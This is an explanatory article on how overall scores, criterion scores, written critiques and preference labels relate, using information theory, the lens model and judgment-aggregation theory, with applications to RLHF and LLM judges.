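# Scalar ratings and written critiques: when an overall score adds information to the reasons behind it

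## What scores, critiques and preference labels record

People who evaluate things for others, such as teachers, interviewers, peer reviewers and the workers who help train chatbots, usually record either an overall verdict or the reasons for it. A verdict may be a grade, a rating out of ten or a choice between two candidates, while reasons may take the form of marks on separate criteria, a list of errors or a paragraph of comments. Many evaluation forms ask for both. This takes more of the rater's time, and the verdict may not add anything a reader could not have worked out from the reasons.

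Take an invented case. Someone on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what to do about a sore back, and a grader compares two answers. Answer A recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. It rambles, misstates how long paracetamol takes to work and leaves out when to see a doctor. Answer B is well organised and covers heat, movement and warning signs, but it also states that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. The grader marks both out of five:

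| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

The grader then writes a two-sentence critique, saying that A gets the medicines right but is muddled and incomplete, and that B is thorough and easy to follow but wrong about ibuprofen. In the last box on the form, the grader picks A as the better answer overall.

The scores and critique on the form don't determine the choice of A. The plain sum favours B by three points, and accuracy would need more than two thirds of the total weight for A to come out ahead. The grader wouldn't want to give accuracy that much weight in every case. If B's mistakes had been a few wrong dates in the history of ibuprofen, B might have earned the same 3 for accuracy, and the grader would have picked B. The critique comes closer to determining the choice because it mentions ibuprofen,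 but the reader has to know what ibuprofen does to someone on warfarin. Another grader who assumed that the patient would check with a pharmacist could have entered the same six numbers and the same two sentences and chosen B.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a real form much like this one, which NVIDIA used to collect over 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Annotators (people paid to label data) rated each answer on five axes, explained their helpfulness rating, then ranked the pair and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The guidelines excluded requests for medical advice, but they include an example similar to the warfarin case, with lower stakes. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other names England but gets the date and city right. Annotators were to rank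 the first answer higher, even though it has two errors and the other has one, because the user asked for the winner.

Sometimes the overall verdict follows from the reasons. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had annotators compare answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and write a short explanation for each judgment. In one example, about the actor Chris Tucker's first film, the annotator rates the answers as tied on relevance, naturalness and safety, but prefers answer A on truthfulness and overall. Because the answers differ on only one criterion, a reader could predict the overall preference from the other four judgments.

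### What each form keeps and discards

The grader's choice of A is a *judged overall score*, a single number or verdict that a rater gives the whole item by judgment, not by formula. It records the result of the rater's weighing, including the influence of anything the rater noticed but didn't write down, but not the reasons for it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A clinician and an AI grader both rated a chatbot's answer incomplete, so their entries would be identical in a file that holds only verdicts. The clinician rated it incomplete because it lacked advice to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the AI grader flagged the absence of warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

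A score can be a judgment even when the rater consults a written standard. The essay-marking instructions in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) describe each level on a scale from 0 to 4, and the marker picks the level whose description best fits the essay overall, even if the essay lacks some of the features listed under that level.

*Itemized reasons* are whatever the rater records point by point. They may be *criterion scores*, each of which rates one named aspect, such as accuracy or style. A criterion score shows roughly how large a strength or weakness is but not what it is, so a dangerous error and a handful of wrong dates can both get a 3. It also omits anything not on the list of criteria, which can be a lot. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, a paper on university marking, notes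 that published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection assembled from such lists had more than 50.

A *written critique* is free text that states what is good or bad about an item and why. It identifies an error but usually doesn't show how serious the error is. For example, "wrong about ibuprofen" could describe a minor slip or a dangerous mistake. Critiques are also selective, since a rater limited to two sentences will leave out most observations.

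A *computed overall score* is a number worked out by a fixed formula from criterion scores or marked errors. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a typical one. Each criterion j is a yes/no check with a result cⱼ of 1 or 0 and a weight wⱼ, and the score is the weighted share of checks that the answer passes:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose the warfarin question had one essential criterion (warns against ibuprofen), one important criterion (explains when to see a doctor) and two optional ones (suggests heat or movement; is easy to follow). Answer A passes only the essential criterion and scores 1.0/2.3, or 0.43. Answer B passes the other three and scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57. B again scores higher, even though the warning has the largest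 weight.

An overall score computed from criterion scores adds no information for a reader who already has those scores and the formula, so only a judged overall score might add any. Unfortunately, evaluation forms and datasets often label both kinds "overall".

A *pairwise preference label* records which of two items a rater prefers overall. The rater doesn't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. In its simplest form, the label doesn't show how much better the preferred item is or whether either item is good. Some versions record part of this information. Wang and colleagues offered three strengths of preference in each direction and an option to reject both answers, and Mikhailov and colleagues allowed ties.

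A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, for checking an item, but usage varies. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes "holistic" rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from "analytic" rubrics, which score each dimension, and "atomic" rubrics, which consist of yes/no checks. The essay scale above is holistic. Below, "rubric" means an analytic or atomic one unless stated otherwise.

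All of this assumes that raters form their reasons and verdict separately, which they may not. The *halo effect* is the tendency of a general impression to pull all criterion scores in the same direction. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) offers it as one possible explanation of why marks for separate aspects of language learners' writing are so close to the overall mark. Sadler describes a more deliberate version, in which markers choose a total from their general impression and then divide the points among the criteria to match it. Had the warfarin grader worked this way, B's clarity might have dropped to 2 and its completeness to 3, and the reasons would have agreed with the verdict. That agreement could not have served as a check, because the grader would have derived the criterion scores from the verdict.

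### Noticing reasons and weighing them

Two graders can notice the same things in an answer and still disagree about how good it is. They can differ in aggregation, which is the separate judgment of how much each reason counts and whether some reasons change the force of others. Sadler observes that markers, as they read, both note particular features and develop a view of how the work comes together. A marker may find an essay brilliant overall although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on each of them.

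When weighted scores are added up, enough strength on one criterion always makes up for weakness on another, which is how B's heat pads and tidy layout outweighed a bleeding risk. A conjunctive rule instead requires a minimum on every criterion, so an answer with a dangerous error fails however well it reads. A disjunctive rule requires a high enough level on only one criterion. Sadler suspects that experienced markers use such rules without knowing it, perhaps different ones at different grade levels, and regards addition as a convenience with no sound theory behind it.

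Reasons can also interact. Clarity improves a correct answer, but it makes a harmful one more likely to be followed, so B's 5 for clarity arguably counts against it. No fixed weight on clarity can capture this, because whether clarity helps or hurts depends on accuracy. A formula could include a term for the combination, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and six criteria already give 15 pairs and over 40 larger groups that might interact. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes the general point about AI training that splitting quality into criteria is easy and the problems begin when developers recombine them.

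Someone has to decide how much each criterion counts toward an overall judgment, but it need not be the rater. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a human study whose instructions told workers to give helpfulness and suitable length equal weight when choosing, and warned that the two might conflict. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators an order of priority, with length as little more than a tie-breaker. Mikhailov and colleagues asked "Which response is best?", which leaves far more of the weighing to the person answering. The more of the weighing the designers do in advance, the less we can learn from a judged overall score, at least if raters follow instructions.

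Some tasks also have criteria that cover everything people mean by quality. Sadler sets aside technical assignments in which students devise a method and markers test whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, adding an overall impression can only introduce error.

Error is possible elsewhere too. The same paper that defends overall judgment lists fatigue, carelessness, bias and the influence of the previous essay in the pile as its familiar faults. When a verdict doesn't match the reasons given, the rater may have seen something that the form had no room for or may have been tired, and the mismatch looks the same on paper in either case.

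### How AI developers use the records

Companies that build chatbots collect these records in very large numbers and use them to train the chatbots. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs of a language model. Second, if several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developers use the rankings to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs, including ones that no human has seen. Fourth, they adjust the chatbot to make it more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels.

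The usual version of this procedure trains the reward model on the label alone and leaves out the grader's two sentences about ibuprofen. The model has to learn what the grader's choices have in common from thousands of examples that don't include the reasons.

Developers can also train a model on rubric scores. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, based on a reference answer, and used the rubrics to reward a second model. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes how developers can use the same kind of score to rank candidate answers or select good training examples. In these cases, a formula calculates the overall score from the reasons. On the warfarin question, training on the preference label would push a chatbot towards answer A, while training on the small rubric above would push it towards B.

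Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs. An LLM judge can use any of the forms described so far. DeLucia and colleagues gave theirs a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist in turn. An LLM judge's overall score can also be either computed or judged. Gunjal and colleagues tried computing a weighted sum of separate checks, and also gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return a single rating from 1 to 10, which left the weighing of the explicit criteria implicit.

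Chen and colleagues see the field moving from overall judgments towards explicit criteria. They welcome this because a single number collapses a many-sided judgment and gives little guidance on what to fix. Universities began making the same change to their marking in the mid-1990s, for similar reasons of openness and consistency, and Sadler argued against it.

### Two questions, and what the score is about

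Whether the score adds information to the reasons is a separate question from whether the reasons add information to the score. In the Chris Tucker example, the overall choice adds nothing to the four criterion judgments, but those judgments add a good deal to the overall choice, because a reader can't tell from "A is better" that the difference was one of fact.

From here on, a judge's overall score provides *added information* about a quantity if the score and the itemized reasons together predict that quantity better than the reasons alone. The same score can add a lot of information about one quantity and none about another.

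An overall score may record the grader's own preference. If a developer wants to know which answer this grader likes better, asking is close to a direct measurement, but it is unclear how much of that preference the developer could already have inferred from the grader's reasons.

It may instead be the preference of a group, such as a chatbot's users or the public. One grader's choice is then a single vote. Coyne points out that annotators can be evidence of what a community thinks simply by being a representative sample of it, as in a poll, and that disagreement among them is then part of what the developer is trying to measure. With several raters, the verdict most of them reach can conflict with the reasons most of them accept. Coyne also allows that representative annotators may have the authority to decide how a system should behave. Their label would then be a decision, and accuracy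 would be the wrong standard for judging it.

The quantity may also be a later fact, such as whether a new employee performs well or whether the patient takes the ibuprofen and bleeds. Such facts provide a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer or the candidate. Sadler argues that essay marking has no such check, so when an overall mark and a formula disagree, nobody can look up which was right. Hiring has an imperfect one, because employers can later see how people performed.

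The answer people prefer can differ from the accurate one, most obviously in medicine. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) is about this problem. Suppose the warfarin grader chose A because they dislike long answers, but didn't write that reason down. The verdict would then add information about the grader's taste, and perhaps a little about other users' taste, but none about the patient's risk of bleeding, even though it happened to favour the safer answer.

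## When one rater's score adds information: the formal account

Whether a developer learns anything new from the warfarin grader's choice depends on what the developer wants to know and what the grader has already written. A single measure can account for both. In what follows, Q is the quantity the developer wants to know, R is the itemized reasons, and S is the judged overall score. Q might be the grader's own preference, the preference of most users, or whether a patient goes on to bleed.

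### Measuring what a score adds

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A reader who has seen the reasons usually remains uncertain about Q to some degree, written H(Q|R). Seeing the score as well brings this down to H(Q|R,S), or leaves it where it was. Added information is the difference:

I(S;Q|R) = H(Q|R) − H(Q|R,S)

The usual name for this quantity is conditional mutual information. It is an average over all the items a rater might judge, and it is never negative. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science show that it is zero exactly when S and Q are independent given R, which means that among items with identical recorded reasons, knowing the score doesn't help in guessing Q.

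Imagine 100 pairs of answers for which a grader has entered the same six criterion scores as in the warfarin case. A panel of pharmacists later judges the first answer safer in 50 pairs and the second safer in the other 50. The criterion scores alone therefore leave one bit of uncertainty about each verdict, as with a coin toss. Suppose the grader's overall choice matches the panel's verdict 80% of the time, whichever answer the grader picks. An 80:20 split has an uncertainty of about 0.72 bits, so the choice adds about 0.28 bits, whereas a choice that matched only half the time would add none.

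Researchers rarely have many items with identical reasons, so they more often use regression, which finds the weighted sum of some variables that best predicts another. They fit the criterion scores to Q and note the share of the variance in Q that the fit explains. By convention this share is written R², which has nothing to do with R for reasons. Then they add S and see how far the share rises. If all the variables follow a joint normal distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve), the rise converts exactly into bits:

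I(S;Q|R) = ½ log₂ [(1 − R² from reasons alone) / (1 − R² from reasons and score)]

With other distributions, the two measures can disagree badly. R² also nearly always rises when a variable is added to the formula, even a column of random numbers, so the comparison needs items that were not used in the fitting.

### Scores that follow from the reasons

If an overall score S is computed from R by a known formula, I(S;Q|R) is zero, even if a random number is added to the result. The general rule, called the *data processing inequality*, is that S can't contain more information about Q than R does if S depends on Q only through R. This kind of dependence is called a Markov chain, written Q → R → S (TTIC course notes).

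The proof is short. We can split the information that reasons and score jointly contain about Q in two ways, depending on which the reader sees first:

I(R,S;Q) = I(R;Q) + I(S;Q|R) = I(S;Q) + I(R;Q|S)

In a Markov chain I(S;Q|R) is zero, so I(S;Q) equals I(R;Q) minus I(R;Q|S). The subtracted term can't be negative, so I(S;Q) can't exceed I(R;Q). *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to compare formulas, written criteria and full texts as predictors of human choices.

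The inequality applies to some judged scores as well as computed ones. Suppose a journal editor gives a paper an overall grade based on a referee's criterion scores, without opening the paper. However experienced the editor is, the grade can't contain any information about that paper that the scores don't.

A reader who doesn't know how a rater weighs the criteria may be able to work it out from the overall scores. Suppose a teacher always forms the overall mark as a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity. One essay gets 4 for accuracy, 2 for clarity and 3.5 overall. Another gets 2, 4 and 2.5. Only one pair of weights fits both essays, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.25 for clarity. The reader couldn't have learned these weights from the criterion scores alone, but once they are known, a third overall mark adds nothing. Real marks contain noise, so learning the weights takes many more than two.

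This is consistent with the inequality because the weights are a further unknown, W. The score adds nothing about any target for a reader who has both R and W, but for a reader who has only R, it is evidence about W and therefore about anything connected with W, including the teacher's own preferences. A student's later success is connected with W only if the teacher has learned from experience what matters for it. In that case, a reader who lacks that experience can learn some of what the teacher learned from the score.

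### Why a score departs from a simple sum

When judged overall scores are plotted against the plain sum of the criterion scores, the points rarely fall on a line. There are five possible causes, and they affect what a reader can learn in different ways.

The rater may give the criteria unequal weights, as the teacher does. The overall score then adds information about the rater's own preference until the reader has worked out the weights. The rater's weights usually matter less for predicting a later fact. Given enough past cases with known outcomes, a regression of outcomes on criterion scores finds the best weights for that prediction without consulting the rater.

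Criteria may also interact. A teacher might add the accuracy and clarity scores but veto any essay that scores below 3 on accuracy, giving it the lowest mark. The recorded scores still determine the mark, so it adds no information for a reader who knows the rule. But the rule is harder to discover than a pair of weights, and someone who has seen only essays scoring 3 or above on accuracy would have no reason to suspect it. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) note in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, an introduction to research on judgment, that when people combine pieces of information other than by adding them up, the importance of any single piece may be impossible to assess.

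The score may also reflect reasons that the rater felt but didn't record. The form may have had no box for them, or the box may have been too coarse, like the 3 for accuracy that could mean a dangerous error or a few wrong dates. A reader can't reconstruct these reasons from R, however well they know the rater's habits. For a reader who knows everything about how the rater weighs and combines the recorded criteria, these reasons are the only source that can add information about a later fact.

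The rest is bias and noise. Whether something counts as bias depends on the target. A grader's dislike of long answers, for example, may be bias for one target but not for another. Noise varies from one occasion to the next and gives no information about any of these targets. The two can be hard to tell apart in data. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study that found that unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team led judges to give longer juvenile sentences. The effect is systematic, but an analyst who didn't check the football results would see only noise.

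| Source of the departure | About the rater's own preference | About a group's preference | About a later fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | Informative until the reader learns them | Counts as one vote | Informative if the rater knows better than the reader what matters |
| Interactions and vetoes | As for weights, but slower to learn | Counts as one vote | As for weights |
| Unrecorded reasons | Informative | Informative if others share them | Informative if they bear on the fact |
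| Stable bias | Informative | Informative if others share it | Uninformative |
| Noise | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative |

### A worked example

Suppose a rating form has fields for two qualities of a piece of work, x₁ and x₂, but not for a third, u, which the rater also notices. The work's true quality is Q = x₁ + x₂ + u, and the rater's overall score is S = x₁ + x₂ + u + e, where e is noise. The variables x₁, x₂, u and e are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

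Variances of independent quantities add, so Q has a variance of 3. The recorded items account for 2 of that 3, a share of 0.67. The score alone accounts for a share of 0.75, which is the squared covariance of S and Q divided by the product of their variances, or 3²/(4 × 3).

To use both, the reader subtracts x₁ + x₂ from S, which leaves u + e. Half the variance of u + e comes from u, so this remainder predicts half the variance of u. Items and score together then explain (2 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83, of the variance in Q. The score raises the share by 0.17, which by the formula above is half a bit. The best prediction of Q is the plain average of S and x₁ + x₂.

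If the rater is much noisier, with the variance of e raised to 4, the score alone explains only 3²/(7 × 3), or 0.43, far less than the items do. But u still makes up a fifth of the variance of the remainder u + e, so the items and the score together explain (2 + 0.2)/3, or 0.73. The score therefore adds information to the items, but it should get less weight, one fifth against four fifths for x₁ + x₂.

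In the last case, the score has its original noise, but a bias b replaces u. This bias also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to Q. The remainder is now b + e, which doesn't help predict u, so the explained share stays at 0.67.

| What the score contains besides x₁ + x₂ | Items alone | Score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, with noise of variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| u, with noise of variance 4 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
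| Bias b, with noise of variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Without data on Q, no one can tell the top row from the bottom row using the items and the score. The items explain half the variance of the score in both cases, and if the variables are normal, the two sets of records look the same in every other respect. A rater whose verdicts go beyond the stated reasons may be perceptive or prejudiced, and only data on the target can show which. If the target is the rater's own liking, x₁ + x₂ + b, the biased score is the one that raises the explained share of the target's variance from 0.67 to 0.83.

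A real rater will probably have some of both. When the score contains u, b and e, u makes up only a third of the remainder. The bias dilutes this useful part, so the gain falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

A badly biased overall score can still help if the same bias also affects the criterion scores, because it can be used to remove that bias. Suppose a single criterion score is Q + b and the overall score is Q + 2b, as might happen when a rater's general mood affects the verdict more than the details. If Q and b have equal variances, the criterion score alone explains half the variance of Q and the overall score alone explains a fifth, but twice the criterion score minus the overall score is exactly Q.

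### Testing for unrecorded reasons

Alur, Laine and their co-authors built a test around a similar example, with recorded features in place of the rater's reasons and an expert's prediction in place of the score. They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Emergency doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine recorded characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

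The doctors did slightly worse than a simple rule of admitting everyone with a risk score above 1. A patient counted as rightly admitted if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or had to come back after being discharged. By that standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time and caught 99% of the patients who needed care. The rule would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98%.

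For the test, Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, then checked how the number of errors would change if the doctors' decisions were swapped within each pair. In most pairs it would not have changed, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The swap would have produced more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in 2. If the doctors' decisions had contained no information beyond the nine characteristics, these two counts should have been about equal. So no formula based on those characteristics could have captured everything the doctors were using.

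I(S;Q|R) was therefore above zero, though few pairs were informative. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful in a hospital. Here a different specialist usually decided on the urgent procedure, which reduces the problem. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, using advisers' actions in place of predictions.

 

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) proposes a way to use added information once a test has found it. The method sorts cases into groups that the available algorithms can't tell apart, then fits a simple regression of the outcome on the human prediction within each group. The regression serves the same purpose for real data as averaging S with x₁ + x₂ did in the example.

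### The lens model equation

Long before these tests, psychologists had a way of splitting a judge's accuracy into parts, based on Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person can't observe the target directly and has to infer it from cues. In an early application from 1955, described by Kaufmann and colleagues, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' measured IQs was 0.47.

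A correlation like that doesn't show whether a judge used the cues well or had some other source of insight. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch (1964), in *Some Methodological Considerations in Multiple-Cue Probability Studies*, and Tucker (1964), in *A Suggested Alternative Formulation*, developed the mathematics for separating the two. The result is the lens model equation:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

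In the original studies the cues are what the experimenter shows the judge. The algebra is the same if we put the rater's criterion scores in their place, and the symbols then have these meanings:

- r is the correlation between the overall score S and the target Q, often called achievement.
- Rₑ is the correlation between Q and the weighted sum of the items that best predicts it. The "e" stands for environment.
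- Rₛ is the correlation between S and the weighted sum of the items that best predicts S.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in Q and in S.

To derive the equation, rescale Q and S so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is then the same as their covariance. Regress each on the items, which splits it into a predicted part and a residual:

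Q = Q̂ + q and S = Ŝ + s

Regression residuals are uncorrelated with every item in the regression, and so with any weighted sum of the items. That makes the covariance of Q̂ with s zero, and likewise that of q with Ŝ. Only two terms are left:

r = cov(Q̂, Ŝ) + cov(q, s)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because Q has a variance of 1, the standard deviation of Q̂ is Rₑ and that of q is √(1 − Rₑ²). The same holds for S with Rₛ. Substituting these values gives the equation.

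In the worked example, the best weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ for both Q and S, so G = 1. Rₑ is √(2/3), or 0.82, and Rₛ is √(2/4), or 0.71. The residuals are u for Q and u + e for S, and their correlation C is 1/√2, or 0.71. The first term is 0.58 and the second is 0.29, so r is 0.87. Its square is 0.75, the share of the variance in Q that the score alone explained.

The information a score adds depends on C. When S is added to a regression that already contains the items, only its residual s is new, and s explains a share C² of the variance in Q that the items leave unexplained. The rise in R² is therefore C²(1 − Rₑ²), which in the example is 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.17, as before. With the noisier rater, C falls to 0.45 and the rise to 0.07. With the biased rater, both are zero. The overall correlation r is a poor guide to added information, since a rater can have a high r just by adding up the items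 sensibly.

The equation also gives the accuracy we would get by replacing the rater with a formula that imitates them. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain that this accuracy is G·Rₑ, because the formula applies the rater's own weights with perfect consistency. It is 0.82 in all three versions of the example. The formula would be more accurate than the noisy rater (0.65) and the biased one (0.58), but less accurate than the original rater (0.87), because it discards u along with the noise.

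C measures valid judgment beyond the *linear* use of the items, some of which may still be predictable from the items. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C can differ from zero because the analyst left out a variable or because the judge used the cues in a nonlinear way. Suppose the product x₁x₂ replaces u in both Q and S in the worked example, and x₁ and x₂ have means of zero. Like u, the product has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with x₁ and x₂, so every linear figure stays the same, including the C of 0.71 and the rise from 0.67 to 0.83. But a reader who puts x₁x₂ into the formula can now predict Q perfectly from the items, so the score adds nothing. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, call C both "non-linear knowledge" and "unmodeled knowledge", and the second name is safer. An analyst who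 finds a positive C should try adding interactions and vetoes to the formula before crediting the rater with unrecorded insight. Measured values of C tend to be much smaller than 0.71, and the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection of studies is 0.05.

*Error Parsing* notes that G depends on the correlations among the cues as well as on the judge's weights. If accuracy and completeness correlate at 0.9, a rater who looks only at accuracy will have a G of 0.9 for a target that depends only on completeness. So when good work tends to be good in every respect, a high G is weak evidence that a rater has the right priorities.

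### What the reasons add, and how much a label can hold

The reverse quantity, I(R;Q|S), is what the reasons add for someone who already has the score. It measures what a developer loses by keeping only the label. Rearranging the two ways of splitting the joint information gives a simple relation:

I(S;Q|R) − I(R;Q|S) = I(S;Q) − I(R;Q)

Whichever record is more informative alone also adds more to the other. In the first version of the worked example, adding the items to the score raises the explained share from 0.75 to 0.83, half the gain from adding the score to the items. With the noisier rater, adding the items raises it from 0.43 to 0.73. Both gains can be large at once, so evidence that reasons are valuable doesn't show that the score is redundant.

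The number of values a score can take also limits how much information it can add. Xie proves in lecture notes on information theory that the uncertainty in a variable with k possible values is at most log₂ k bits, reached when all the values are equally likely. A choice between two answers can therefore convey at most 1 bit, and a ten-point rating at most about 3.3 bits. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines comparisons to allow ties, which raises their limit to about 1.6 bits. The form that Wang and colleagues used has seven possible entries, so its limit is about 2.8 bits.

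Actual labels carry less information than the scale allows. If a rater gives a 7 or an 8 to 90% of answers, in equal numbers, and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight points, each score on the ten-point scale conveys at most 1.7 bits. Anything a reader could have guessed from the reasons also doesn't count as added information. When the reasons let a reader predict a two-way choice correctly nine times out of ten, the choice can add at most 0.47 bits about anything, including the rater's own preference.

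A higher limit doesn't guarantee a more useful label. *When Less Is More* (2025) analyses graded comparisons in which the stated strength of preference is unrelated to the real difference between the items. With many comparisons, averaging the graded answers puts two items in the wrong order more often than averaging only the direction of each preference. By the data processing inequality, dropping the strengths can't add information. It helps because the strengths are noise, and averaging the graded answers counts them as if they were meaningful. Ratings have a different weakness, since two items can both get a 7 even if one is better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that this rounding makes ratings much less efficient than comparisons for producing a fine-grained ranking, even when the raters make no errors.

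A written critique can carry far more information than a score. A rater who picks one of 1,000 equally likely sentences conveys about 10 bits, though many of those bits may concern wording rather than Q. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for training models with feedback in words, orders the methods by how much they compress the critique, from those that keep all of it to those that reduce it to a single number. It also warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

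## Combining several raters: reasons and verdicts can disagree

If one rater derives a verdict from criterion judgments by a known rule, the verdict adds no information to those judgments. The same isn't true of the totals for a group of raters. Suppose three graders check a chatbot's answer against a rubric that passes an answer only if it is both accurate and safe, and all three apply the rule correctly:

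| | Accurate? | Safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Grader 2 | Yes | No | Fail |
| Grader 3 | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Most of the graders call the answer accurate and most call it safe, but most fail it. Each grader is being consistent, because a pass requires judging the answer both accurate and safe, and only grader 1 does. A developer who keeps only the counts for the two criteria, two to one in each case, can't work out the majority verdict. If grader 2 had judged the answer both accurate and safe and grader 3 had judged it neither, the counts would have been the same, but most graders would have passed the answer.

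### From courtrooms to a theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges in articles from 1986 and 1993. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges who split as the graders did would find, by majority, that there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, but rule the defendant not liable. Legal writers call this the *doctrinal paradox* because legal doctrine connects the questions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a broader name, the *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that reaches decisions by reasoning.

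The conflict can be more extreme than in the table. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so a majority accepts each condition, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

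List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. In their theorem, two or more people judge a set of connected statements, such as "accurate", "safe", "accurate and safe" and "not both accurate and safe". Each person's judgments are complete (for every statement, they accept it or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept any listed statement that follows from the ones they accept). No method of combining these judgments can always give the group judgments with the same three properties while meeting three further conditions:

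- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of individual judgments that have the three properties.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

The table above is enough to prove the theorem for three raters. Two raters accept "accurate", two accept "safe" and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must treat all three statements alike. If it accepts them all, it must also accept "accurate and safe" by closure, which contradicts "not both". If it rejects them all, it must accept "accurate and safe" by completeness, which implies the "accurate" it has rejected. Under universal domain,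 the group cannot rule out this combination of votes in advance.

The proof extends to any larger odd number of raters if we add pairs of raters, one who accepts both criteria and one who accepts neither. With an even number, half the raters can accept "accurate and safe" while the other half accept its negation. The group then has to accept both the statement and its negation, or neither.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. If graders differ only in strictness, for instance, we can line them up so that those who accept any given statement all stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of graders, the majority then always agrees with the middle grader, whose judgments are consistent. A group could also let one member decide. Or it could accept a statement only if more than two thirds of its members do, but this would leave every statement in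 the table undecided. For a rubric, systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, because it treats the verdict like any other statement, even though the graders' own rule makes the verdict depend on the criteria.

### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

The *premise-based procedure* takes a majority vote on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, which would pass the answer in the table. The *conclusion-based procedure* takes a majority vote on the verdict alone, which would fail it.

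When a rubric requires every criterion, the conclusion-based procedure is the stricter of the two. If most graders think an answer meets every criterion, then each criterion also has majority support, so any answer that passes a vote on the verdict also passes a vote on the criteria. The conclusion-based procedure therefore passes fewer answers that should fail, but it also fails more answers that should pass.

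List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often the two procedures disagree. If each grader is equally likely to accept both criteria, only the first, only the second or neither, the procedures disagree about 9% of the time with three graders and 25% with a very large group. In large groups, small departures from these equal chances can change the disagreement rate a lot. If each grader has a 26% chance of accepting both criteria and a 24% chance of accepting neither, the procedures disagree 54% of the time with 1,001 graders.

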